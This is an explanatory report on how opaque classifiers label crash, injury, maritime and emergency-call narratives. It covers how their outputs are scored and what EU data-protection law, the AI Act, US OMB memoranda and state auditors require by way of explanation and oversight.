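# Explaining opaque text classifiers in public-safety records: what law and auditors require and what current methods deliver

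## What safety-record classifiers do and why their decisions are hard to explain

A safety-record classifier is software that reads the free text in an official safety record and assigns it a label from a fixed list. Police officers, employers, ships' crews and emergency-call operators write the text, and public agencies need the labels to count incidents such as crashes in work zones, injuries from falls and near misses that began with a failed alarm. People used to assign the labels by hand. Language models now do much of this work, but seldom with a usable explanation of why a text received its label.

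Safety records usually combine prose with coded data. In a crash report, the officer describes the events in a narrative of a few sentences and also fills in coded fields by choosing entries from a fixed list. For example, the *MMUCC Crash Report* (2017), the model form of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has a coded field headed "Secondary Crash?" with two permitted answers, no and yes. The narratives can be very short. Those in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026), taken from Arkansas fatal-crash records, average 35 words.

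The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries a year in its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet gym floor while mopping and fractured an arm. The occupation, the kind of injury, the body part, the event and the object involved each get a separate code. In 2014, software assigned 26% of the occupation codes and none of the others. By 2021, it assigned 81% to 95% of the codes, depending on which of six fields was being coded, and in 2023 it assigned 72% to 89%, according to the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

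Near-miss reports describe accidents that almost happened. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025) covers 19,161 events from eight shipping companies. Expert reviewers had coded a causal factor for about 2% of them. A large language model (LLM), which generates text and can classify records from written instructions, assigned at least one causal factor to nearly all of them. Emergency-call centres and police forces hold similar text in their dispatch logs and incident reports.

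Agencies use the labels to correct coded fields that officers filled in wrongly. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) cites an earlier statewide analysis in Kentucky, which found that only 8–13% of the crashes marked "secondary" in 2015–2017 were truly secondary. Checking a narrative by hand takes about three minutes, so checking the state's roughly 150,000 crashes a year would take about 7,500 hours. Agencies also use labels to count causes, as in the maritime programme, and to decide where to spend money. Bharati and colleagues note that transportation departments use crash records to rank investments and design countermeasures. Agencies use other labels to route cases, for instance to send a doubtful injury narrative to a human coder.

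### One narrative, four classifiers

A classifier might be used to decide whether this invented narrative describes a secondary crash: "Unit 1 was northbound on the interstate and braked for traffic stopped by an earlier collision. Unit 2 failed to slow and struck Unit 1 from behind."

The US Federal Highway Administration defines a secondary crash as one that results from an original crash and happens either at the scene or in the queue behind it, in either direction. Pecheux, Carrick and Pecheux (2023), in *Secondary Crash Research*, read 275 Florida reports of crashes marked as secondary and sorted those with a stated cause into six types. A rear-end crash in the queue from a prior crash was one of the two most common types.

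Officers often fill in the "secondary crash" field incorrectly. Many take "secondary" to mean a second impact within one crash, as when a car bounces off a barrier into another car. Official definitions also differ, so a classifier's labels depend on which one its makers chose. The national model criteria include a crash in the queue from any prior traffic incident, such as a breakdown, while the Highway Administration's wording requires a prior crash.

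**A keyword rule** is the simplest way to label the narrative. For example, a rule might flag any record in which "earlier", "another" or "ahead" occurs within three words of "crash", "accident" or "collision". It would flag the example because it contains "earlier collision", and anyone can identify those two words as the reason. The rule's mistakes are just as easy to see. It would wrongly flag a record in which a driver mentioned "another accident last year", and it would miss "traffic backed up from a wreck". Zhang and Chen describe a similar problem in real records, where "construction truck" can trigger a work-zone rule even though the truck was nowhere near a work zone. Keyword rules are interpretable classifiers, meaning that people can read the actual decision rule.

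**Logistic regression** on word counts learns from labelled examples how strongly each word points towards yes or no. To label a record, the software adds the weights of the words present to a starting value and converts the total into a probability. If the starting value is −2.0 and the weights are 1.4 for "earlier", 0.7 for "traffic", 0.6 for "stopped", 0.3 for "collision" and zero for everything else, the total for the example is 1.0. A reader can check this sum, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts into a probability of 0.73.

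The sum ignores word order. "Traffic had stopped earlier for a red light, and the collision followed" contains the same four words and also scores 0.73, although it doesn't describe a secondary crash. Oh reports the same problem with injury records, where "A man fell on a car" and "A car fell on a man" have identical word counts. The reason for the label is still visible here, but it is a poor one.

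**A fine-tuned encoder** handles word order far better. BERT, a widely used encoder from Google, has 110 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. Google first set them by training the model to fill in missing words in a large body of text. An agency then trains the model further on its own labelled records. The software splits the narrative into word pieces and represents each as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model recalculates every list using the others, so that the numbers for "collision" come to depend on nearby words such as "earlier" and "stopped". A final step turns a weighted sum of the resulting numbers into a probability, much as logistic regression does.

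A reader cannot trace the reason for a decision through the encoder's final weights, because they apply to several hundred unnamed numbers, each of which depends on the whole sentence. The model also doesn't contain the definition of a secondary crash. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues, 2025) points out that BERT relies on patterns in its training data and takes no account of what the categories mean. Some of these patterns may be shortcuts. Kentucky's reviewed crashes cluster in cities and on major highways, so a model trained on them could come to treat the word "interstate" as evidence of a secondary crash in itself. A reviewer could detect this in a logistic regression by checking the word's weight, but an encoder has no such weight to check.

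**An LLM** needs no labelled examples because the definition goes in its written instructions, called a prompt. Zhang and Chen's prompt listed the causal links that count, such as queues, debris and distraction by emergency crews, and specified that closeness in time or place was not enough. They instructed the model to answer no, with a probability near 0.5, where the narrative gave no definite link. They revised the prompt in three rounds after studying the errors. The model had to return an answer, a probability and an explanation of one or two sentences. For the invented narrative, it might return yes, 0.95, and a note that Unit 1 had braked for a queue caused by an earlier collision.

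The model generates this explanation as it generates any other text. The reason may be a good one, and this output looks the easiest of the four to explain, but nothing in the procedure ties the reason to the calculation that produced the "yes". *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) observes that an LLM's stated confidence is also generated text, not a measured probability. The prompt is readable, but it doesn't fully determine how a model will answer. Bharati and colleagues told six LLMs to use only what a narrative stated or "strongly supported", and otherwise to return a code for unknown. With identical instructions, the models gave a specific answer for between 25% and 43% of the values, depending on the model.

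Jev, a newer kind of model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, returns a probability for each option on a fixed list and writes no text. Rafe and Das ran it on about 500,000 narratives from a Texas archive of roughly five million. Encoders, LLMs and Jev are all opaque classifiers, or black boxes, meaning that people cannot tell how they get from a text to a label by inspecting them.

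### How to score the labels

Agencies accept opacity largely because these models can make fewer mistakes. For instance, fine-tuned encoders clearly beat logistic regression at identifying Kentucky's secondary crashes. Such comparisons use a few measures, illustrated here with a small table of invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 narratives include 200 true secondary crashes, and a classifier flags 250 of the narratives.

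| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly secondary | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Not secondary | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 150 of 250, or 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases found, here 150 of 200, or 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. It falls sharply if either one is low. Whether false alarms or missed cases matter more depends on the job. Zhang and Chen suggest that many agencies will worry more about missed secondary crashes, since the records have long undercounted them and an analyst can throw out false alarms by hand.

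The classifier in the table labels 850 of 1,000 records correctly, an accuracy of 0.85. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no" would score 0.80 without finding any secondary crashes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The classifier flags 25% of records and 20% are truly secondary, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which gives (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57 for the classifier and 0 for the program that always answers "no".

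Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters a great deal for safety records, where most categories are rare. In the Arkansas data, 97.9% of fatal crashes had nothing to do with a work zone. Bharati and colleagues found that always choosing the most common code matched the official database more often than any of their six LLMs did, even though that strategy has a kappa of zero.

All of these figures also depend on who decided which records counted as secondary. Oh reports that when two experts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics coded the same injury narratives, they agreed about 70% of the time. So a high score against one expert's codes partly measures how well the software has learned that expert's habits.

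### Four sources of opacity

"The model is a black box" can mean several different things, and they call for different remedies.

The source of opacity described above is complexity. Even people who can inspect every parameter of an encoder may be unable to tell why it made a decision, because the calculation is too large to follow.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle to explaining a classifier's decisions. A vendor may keep its parameters, training data or test results secret. TypeSafe states that it trains Jev to give probabilities that match outcomes, but Rafe and Das found that it had published no figures on whether they do. Public bodies' models can also be unavailable to outsiders. In October 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not yet share its fine-tuned injury model. Contracts and disclosure rules can address secrecy, but they don't make a model's calculation simpler.

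Another difficulty is that the model behind a commercial product name may change at any time without notice. Bharati and colleagues used commercial LLMs through ordinary web interfaces and could record only the product names, because the providers showed no more specific version identifiers. Someone who asks in two years why a record received its label may be unable to run the same model, and any explanation would then describe the model that replaced it. An agency can avoid this by running a model with downloadable parameters on its own machines and keeping a copy. Zhang and Chen also recommend running models locally for privacy, because crash narratives often contain names and licence numbers.

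The last source is the gap between the narrative and what happened, which lies outside the software. If the officer in the example had written only "braked for stopped traffic", all four classifiers should answer no. They would classify the text correctly but be wrong about the crash. Of the 275 Florida narratives that Pecheux and colleagues read, 18.5% mentioned no earlier event, although all came from crashes marked as secondary. Rafe and Das accordingly limit their claims to what a narrative states, not what occurred. The gap affects keyword rules as much as LLMs, and no explanation of a model can close it. Closing it requires video or an account from a witness or the officer.

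### Who wants an explanation, and of what

An explanation may concern the whole system or a single label. For the logistic regression above, the full list of weights explains the system, and the sum of four weights explains one label. With an opaque classifier, an agency may have one kind of explanation without the other. It could publish its definitions, training data and error rates and still be unable to tell a driver why her crash got its label. It could also give a sensible reason for that label without knowing whether the classifier mislabels half of all night-time crashes.

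An analyst cleaning up a database mostly wants to find patterns of error, such as a model repeatedly confusing second impacts with second crashes. Auditors need to know what the system is for, which version ran and how often it is wrong, and they may ask to trace a sample of labels. In court, the dispute is likely to be about one record and whether the method used to label it is reliable.

The person or firm described in the record wants to know only what in the text led to the label and what would have changed it. They might ask because a label can imply who was at fault. In one of the maritime examples, someone moving a chair on a ship's bridge bumped a switch, and three watertight doors closed and cut two electrical cables. The causal factors that the LLM extracted included "Carelessness", which puts the blame on a crew member, and "Poor/Bad Design", which puts it on whoever left the switch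 exposed.

In both Europe and the United States, the legal duties to explain a label depend largely on whether the agency uses it to describe groups or in ways that affect particular people or organisations. Title 44 of the U.S. Code (2022) defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. It contrasts this with any administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement or judicial use that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of an identifiable respondent, meaning a person or organisation that supplied the information or is its subject. European data-protection law makes a similar distinction. The UK Statistics Authority's *Guidance on the Safeguards of Statistical Processing* (2018) cites a recital of the General Data Protection Regulation under which statistical results are aggregates and do not support decisions about any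 particular person.

The maritime reports are clearly for statistical use. Companies submit them under a federal pledge of confidentiality, so an agency can use the label "Carelessness" to count causes but not to support action against the company that sent the report. Spending decisions are harder to categorize. *Next-Generation Traffic Incident Management*, a US factsheet for road agencies, lists the number of secondary crashes as a performance measure and links such data to the allocation of resources. A wrong count does not single out any driver, but it may lead an agency to spend money on the wrong stretch of road.

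Labels produced to improve a state's crash totals can become part of records about individuals without anyone intending it. Crash records begin as police documents about identifiable people. In one of the Florida cases that Pecheux and colleagues describe, for example, the driver who caused the secondary crash received a citation for careless driving. An agency can keep a classifier's labels in a separate research table and use them only for counting, but if it overwrites the coded field with them, each label becomes part of the record of a particular driver's crash.

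## What European law and auditors require

European law contains no general duty to explain a classifier's labels. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. The AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for a fixed list of "high-risk" uses. Most labels on crash and injury records fall outside both laws' rules, but a label that sets the priority of an emergency call can fall under both. State auditors can examine labels whether or not those rules apply.

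### The right to an explanation in data-protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article permits such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented, and it requires safeguards in each case. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences.

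The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient in an automated assessment. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic nor properly explained why it couldn't. The Vienna court enforcing this finding then asked the CJEU what the agency must do in practice.

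According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible to the person who asked. A full description of every step is also insufficient, according to the case summary on the Data Protection Hub. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change to the input that would have changed the outcome.

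An agency could not comply with the ruling by publishing the parameters of an encoder-based text classifier. An LLM's stated reasons are concise and intelligible, but they may not reflect the principles "actually applied", which the Court asked for. The ruling therefore gives legal weight to faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model used, but it does not set a measure of how faithful a simplified account must be.

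The Court also limited what companies can withhold as trade secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that Austria's data-protection act had contained such a rule.

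These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A dispatch centre that buys its classifier is usually the controller, even though the vendor holds the technical details. Unless its contract entitles it to those details, the centre may have to give a caller an explanation it cannot produce.

### When a safety label falls outside the right

The right to information about the logic applies only to decisions about a particular person. If an agency uses the label only to count secondary crashes, it makes no such decision, so a driver named in the record cannot demand the logic behind the label. She can still ask for a copy of her data, including the label, under Article 15 and ask the agency to correct it under Article 16, although Article 89 lets national law restrict both rights for statistical work. A shipping company named in a near-miss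 report has none of these rights, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

Human review can also take a label outside Article 22, but guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU went further and treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a dispatch centre whose staff almost always accept the software's priority label could not safely argue that a human had made the decision.

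A separate law, Directive 2016/680 (the Law Enforcement Directive), applies when police and similar authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have adverse legal effects on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 14, which grants the right of access, does not mention the logic of automated decisions. Only recital 38 lists an explanation among the safeguards that national law should provide, and recitals do not create rights of their own.

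The same crash narrative can fall under either the directive or the GDPR, depending on the purpose of the processing. The directive applies while a police force uses the narrative to investigate dangerous driving. If the force compiles accident statistics from it, the GDPR applies instead, under Article 9 of the directive.

### Which classifiers the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. An agency that trains its own encoder is both. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a first official interpretation of the high-risk rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

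The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to generate an output. Encoders and LLMs do this, but a handwritten keyword rule probably does not, because recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. An emergency service could therefore avoid the Act by sorting calls with a keyword rule, even if the rule made more mistakes than an encoder.

The classification then depends on the system's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas. Having a human make the final decision does not exempt a system. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not exempt it either if the vendor's marketing promotes them. An agency that adapts a general-purpose LLM to a listed use can itself become the provider, with all the provider's duties. A dispatch centre might become one by prompting a commercial LLM to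 rank incoming calls.

Two entries in Annex III matter most for safety text. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid. The European Commission suggests reading "calls" in line with telecommunications law, which also includes text messages and video. It counts software as high-risk if it uses keywords extracted from calls to rank their urgency, or if it only alerts a call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency. Point 5(d) does not cover a tool that transcribes calls on a bad line and picks out keywords, if the tool does not evaluate or classify the calls.

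Annex III does not specify whether point 5(d) covers software that sorts old dispatch logs for statistics. The draft guidelines exclude a training simulator partly because it does not classify "incoming real-time calls". The same reasoning would exclude software that classifies old logs, but the draft gives no such example.

Point 6 covers five uses by or for law enforcement:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
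- lie detection
- evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal case
- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending
- profiling people in the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime.

Much police text work falls outside this list. The European Commission does not count data extraction, document clustering or indexing as "evaluating the reliability of evidence". It also excludes systems that predict where road accidents are likely, and software that reads crime reports, including descriptions of suspects, to link incidents into a possible series.

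Crash records are closer to the boundary of point 6 than these examples suggest. Reliability of evidence includes whether a witness's statement is internally consistent and fits the verified facts. A classifier that compares a narrative with its coded fields to clean up a database is not evaluating evidence. But if investigators used similar software to judge whether a driver's account was credible in a criminal case, point 6 would apply.

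Administrative offences also fall outside point 6. This complicates traffic cases because countries differ in which driving offences they treat as crimes. The CJEU applies its own criteria to decide whether an offence is criminal, including the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty, so the national label is not decisive.

### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from high-risk status if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider can rely on any of four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

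Recital 53's examples of narrow procedural tasks include software that "transforms unstructured data into structured data" and software that "classifies incoming documents into categories". The European Commission reads these phrases much more narrowly than their literal wording, which would cover almost every classifier of safety narratives. Sorting school applications by grade level and filing visa documents into fixed folders both qualify. Ranking documents, scoring them or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" does not, because each involves a value judgement that matters to the later decision. On that reading, sorting emergency messages by language could be a procedural task, but not sorting them by urgency.

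The exemption for software that improves finished human work is relevant to agencies that correct officers' coded fields. Software can qualify if it flags errors or contradictions in a completed form, but not if it produces a materially different result or alters someone's legal position. If a listed police use were involved, a tool that alerted an officer to a conflict between a field and the narrative would have a better claim to the exemption than one that overwrote the field.

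Under the Commission's draft, components whose joint output influences a decision count as a single system, so splitting a system into modest parts does not avoid high-risk status. For example, a keyword extractor that feeds a high-risk triage model is also high-risk.

The exemption does not apply to profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or sex may or may not be profiling, depending on the purpose. A label such as "habitually reckless driver" evaluates a person, unlike "rear-end crash in a queue", which describes an event. A triage label may also count as profiling, since it is often a judgement about someone's health.

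Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their assessment, show it to the national authority on request and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the legislators kept a simplified version, as the law firm Cooley explains. A crash classifier that matches nothing in Annex III does not need the exemption, so this registration duty does not apply to it.

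### What a high-risk classifier needs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace problems and monitor performance. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, describe its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

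Article 14 requires that a system be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), interpret a label correctly and override it.

None of these articles requires an interpretable classifier, feature attributions or any other method of explanation. The words "where applicable" suggest that a system might lawfully have no explanation tool. A vendor could argue that error rates for each type of call, a warning about poor transcripts and an override button are enough for a call-taker to interpret a label. The text of the Act supports that reading, but it also supports the opposing one, that nobody can properly "interpret" a label without knowing what in the call produced it.

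Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a separate right to a clear explanation from the deployer of how the AI system contributed to it and what the decision's "main elements" were (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't cover critical infrastructure, such as safety components in road-traffic management, and EU or national law can restrict it.

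Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human makes the final decision. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it mainly covers decisions that people make with the help of software.

It also requires less explanation of the model. Suppose a dispatcher put a call in the lower-priority queue after software rated it non-urgent. The dispatch centre could explain that the software supplied a rating, that the dispatcher checked it against the transcript, and that the patient was awake and breathing normally. The centre could say all this without explaining how the model calculated the rating. But if the dispatcher had simply accepted the rating, the main elements of the decision would be whatever led the classifier to that rating, and the centre would have to explain an opaque model.

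Guidance on how to answer requests well is still developing. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes guidelines that would have deployers explain decisions proactively and give people a way to complain if they don't. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' manual for organisations, includes a section on responding to requests.

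### The postponement and the status of Article 86

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules, the requirements in Articles 12 to 14 and the duties of providers and deployers.

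The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore formally applies already.

The practical effect of Article 86 is doubtful for now. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027. One could argue that Article 86 doesn't depend on Article 6(2), because it refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists.

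Article 111(2) is a harder obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before the high-risk rules start, "this Regulation" applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. This wording covers the whole Act except its prohibitions, so it appears to suspend Article 86 for every high-risk system now in use. On this reading, someone who called an ambulance in December 2026 could not yet use Article 86 to demand an explanation of the software's part in the decision.

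Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The safer reading is that a public dispatch centre has until then to make a classifier it already uses comply, unless it changes the design significantly after December 2027. A classifier it first introduces after December 2027 must comply from the start. Cooley presents the 2030 deadline as a general extension for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but the sentence that sets the date is in a paragraph about systems already in service, and the European Commission described the same date as part of the Act before the Omnibus became law.

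### A crash label and an emergency-call label

Suppose an agency trains one encoder on two tasks. The first is to classify whether the narrative about Unit 1 and Unit 2 describes a secondary crash, for a research table used for annual totals. The second is to set the priority of a text message to the emergency number: "We hit the car in front, in the jam behind another crash. My passenger can't feel her legs." The two texts could describe the same event, and the model is equally opaque in both cases.

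| | Secondary-crash label for statistics | Priority label for an emergency message |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a person | None directly | May delay or speed up help |
| GDPR right to the logic | No | Yes, if the software decides alone or staff merely follow it |
| Place in Annex III | None | Point 5(d) |
| Exemption under Article 6(3) | Not needed | Very unlikely, because the label judges urgency |
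| Articles 12 to 14 | Do not apply | From December 2027, or by August 2030 for a public system already in use |
| Article 86 | Does not apply | Formally in force, but probably suspended for systems already in use |

If the agency also writes the crash label into the police record, the legal position is less clear. The label still describes a collision, and structuring information is not by itself a high-risk use. But an officer might rely on the label when deciding whether to cite the second driver. That would be a decision about an identifiable person, so the agency would have to consider which data-protection law applied, whether the officer had really reviewed the label and whether the offence was criminal. These questions depend on how the label is used, even when the classifier is the same, so an agency needs to record what it uses a label for as carefully as how it produces one.

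### What state auditors check

Audit offices can examine software that neither law treats as risky. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the independent auditor of Dutch central government, has done some of the most detailed work of this kind in Europe. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presents the court's audit framework, which has questions about governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. It concludes that "an algorithm does not have to be a black box". The court also found that the government paid too little attention to private citizens, and recommended that it take more account of their questions.

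The auditors then applied the framework to nine working algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The sample ranged from software that sends traffic fines to the right address to systems that partly automated decisions on housing benefit. The auditors chose the nine through a risk analysis, according to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), so the result does not show that two-thirds of all government algorithms are deficient. They warned of dangers including discrimination and insecure personal data. Explaining individual outputs would not by itself remove either.

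One of the nine was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when crime is likely. The Dutch auditors examined it even though the European Commission would leave such a system off the high-risk list as long as it did not link its predictions to identifiable people. Auditors could likewise ask a road agency who is responsible for its crash classifier, how often it is wrong and who can change it, even if the AI Act sets no requirements for the classifier.

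The Netherlands Court of Audit also noted that staff at the Dutch Social Insurance Bank had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse because the Bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. An agency that withdraws an opaque classifier faces similar drawbacks, and if nobody has time to read the narratives, errors in the coded fields will stay there.

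A later survey suggests that many agencies had not yet done the basic preparation for such an audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported using or having used, 167 of them still experimental. The police reported the most, with 23. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Article 6(3) may strengthen that incentive, since it lets providers judge whether their own systems are exempt from most of the high-risk duties.

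Annex III does list assessing a person's risk of reoffending. In February 2026, Dutch justice inspectors reported that the probation service had used algorithms full of errors to assess this risk in prisoners, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

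## What United States law and auditors require

US federal law, like European law, imposes no general duty to explain a classifier's labels. White House rules for federal agencies' most consequential uses of AI require testing, human oversight and a chance to appeal, but not explanations. Older laws impose duties to give reasons, keep accurate records and publish methods, and they apply equally to labels from an LLM, a keyword rule or a clerk. Most of these laws bind only federal agencies, but states and cities hold most crash reports and dispatch logs.

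### Which federal uses are high-impact

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the current AI rules in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, also known as memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition also covers effects on privacy, access to government services, public safety and critical infrastructure, as well as some effects on companies, which the GDPR does not protect.

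OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and, in law enforcement, risk assessments of individuals. The presumption would probably cover software that ranked emergency calls for a federal dispatch centre. It would not cover the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury codes, because the Bureau uses them to count injuries, not to make decisions about individual workers or employers.

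It is harder to decide whether using labels to guide enforcement is high-impact. Suppose the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, used an encoder to find crash narratives that mention a tired driver, and then investigated the companies with the most such crashes. The labels would be a principal basis for choosing those companies, and an investigation can end in a fine or an order to stop operating. If the labels were only one of twenty factors, the FMCSA could plausibly argue that the use was not high-impact. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* points out that OMB has not explained the phrase "a principal basis", and reads it as an important factor that need not be the predominant one.

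Whether the rules apply also depends on the type of software. OMB's definition of AI covers any model that learns from data, however simple, but excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, such as keyword rules. Friedler and Selbst (2025) explain in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the definition includes logistic regression, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks. An agency that replaced an encoder with logistic regression to make its labels easier to explain would therefore still have to follow the high-impact rules, but would not if it switched to a keyword rule.

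### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, OMB requires an agency to:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and an accountable official signs
- monitor the system for poor performance and adverse effects
- train its operators to interpret the output and act on it
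- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

None of the seven requires an account of why a system produced a particular output. An agency without access to a vendor's model can test it by sending queries and observing the answers. OMB therefore accepts opaque models as long as the agency tests and supervises them. It does have a mild preference for explainable ones. Under the memorandum, agencies' internal policies should aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible", but that wording would easily allow an agency to justify choosing an encoder because it made fewer mistakes.

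Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. They must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. But an agency can keep running a tool without following the practices if an official determines in writing that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition. Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

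An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a specific system, but only after finding that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an October 2026 revision lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's directive, including its bans on certain uses.

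### What happened to notice and explanation

The 2025 memorandum replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. Friedler and Selbst argue that the two are strikingly similar, since the new administration kept the minimum practices and the duty to stop non-compliant uses. Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum, so she has some stake in its legacy, but the texts bear out the claim about structure. The changes are larger in the provisions that matter to someone who wants to know why a system labelled them as it did. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) went further on each of these points:

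| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a service uses AI | Required for people likely to be affected | No equivalent |
| Notice of an adverse decision that results from AI | Required if the AI affects rights | No equivalent |
| Explanation of that decision | Agencies must meet any existing duty to explain | No equivalent |
| Human review or appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
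| Choice of a human alternative | Required, with conditions | Only in pilots, when possible |

Losing the notices probably matters more than losing the line about explanations, because people can't use their chance to appeal an AI-enabled decision if they don't know that software was involved. The line about explanations only told agencies to respect duties set elsewhere. A footnote to it gave useful guidance on what an explanation should contain. Agencies were to describe the data behind the decision, the design of the system and its place in the wider process. They did not have to reconstruct exactly how a model reached its conclusion, which might be technically impossible.

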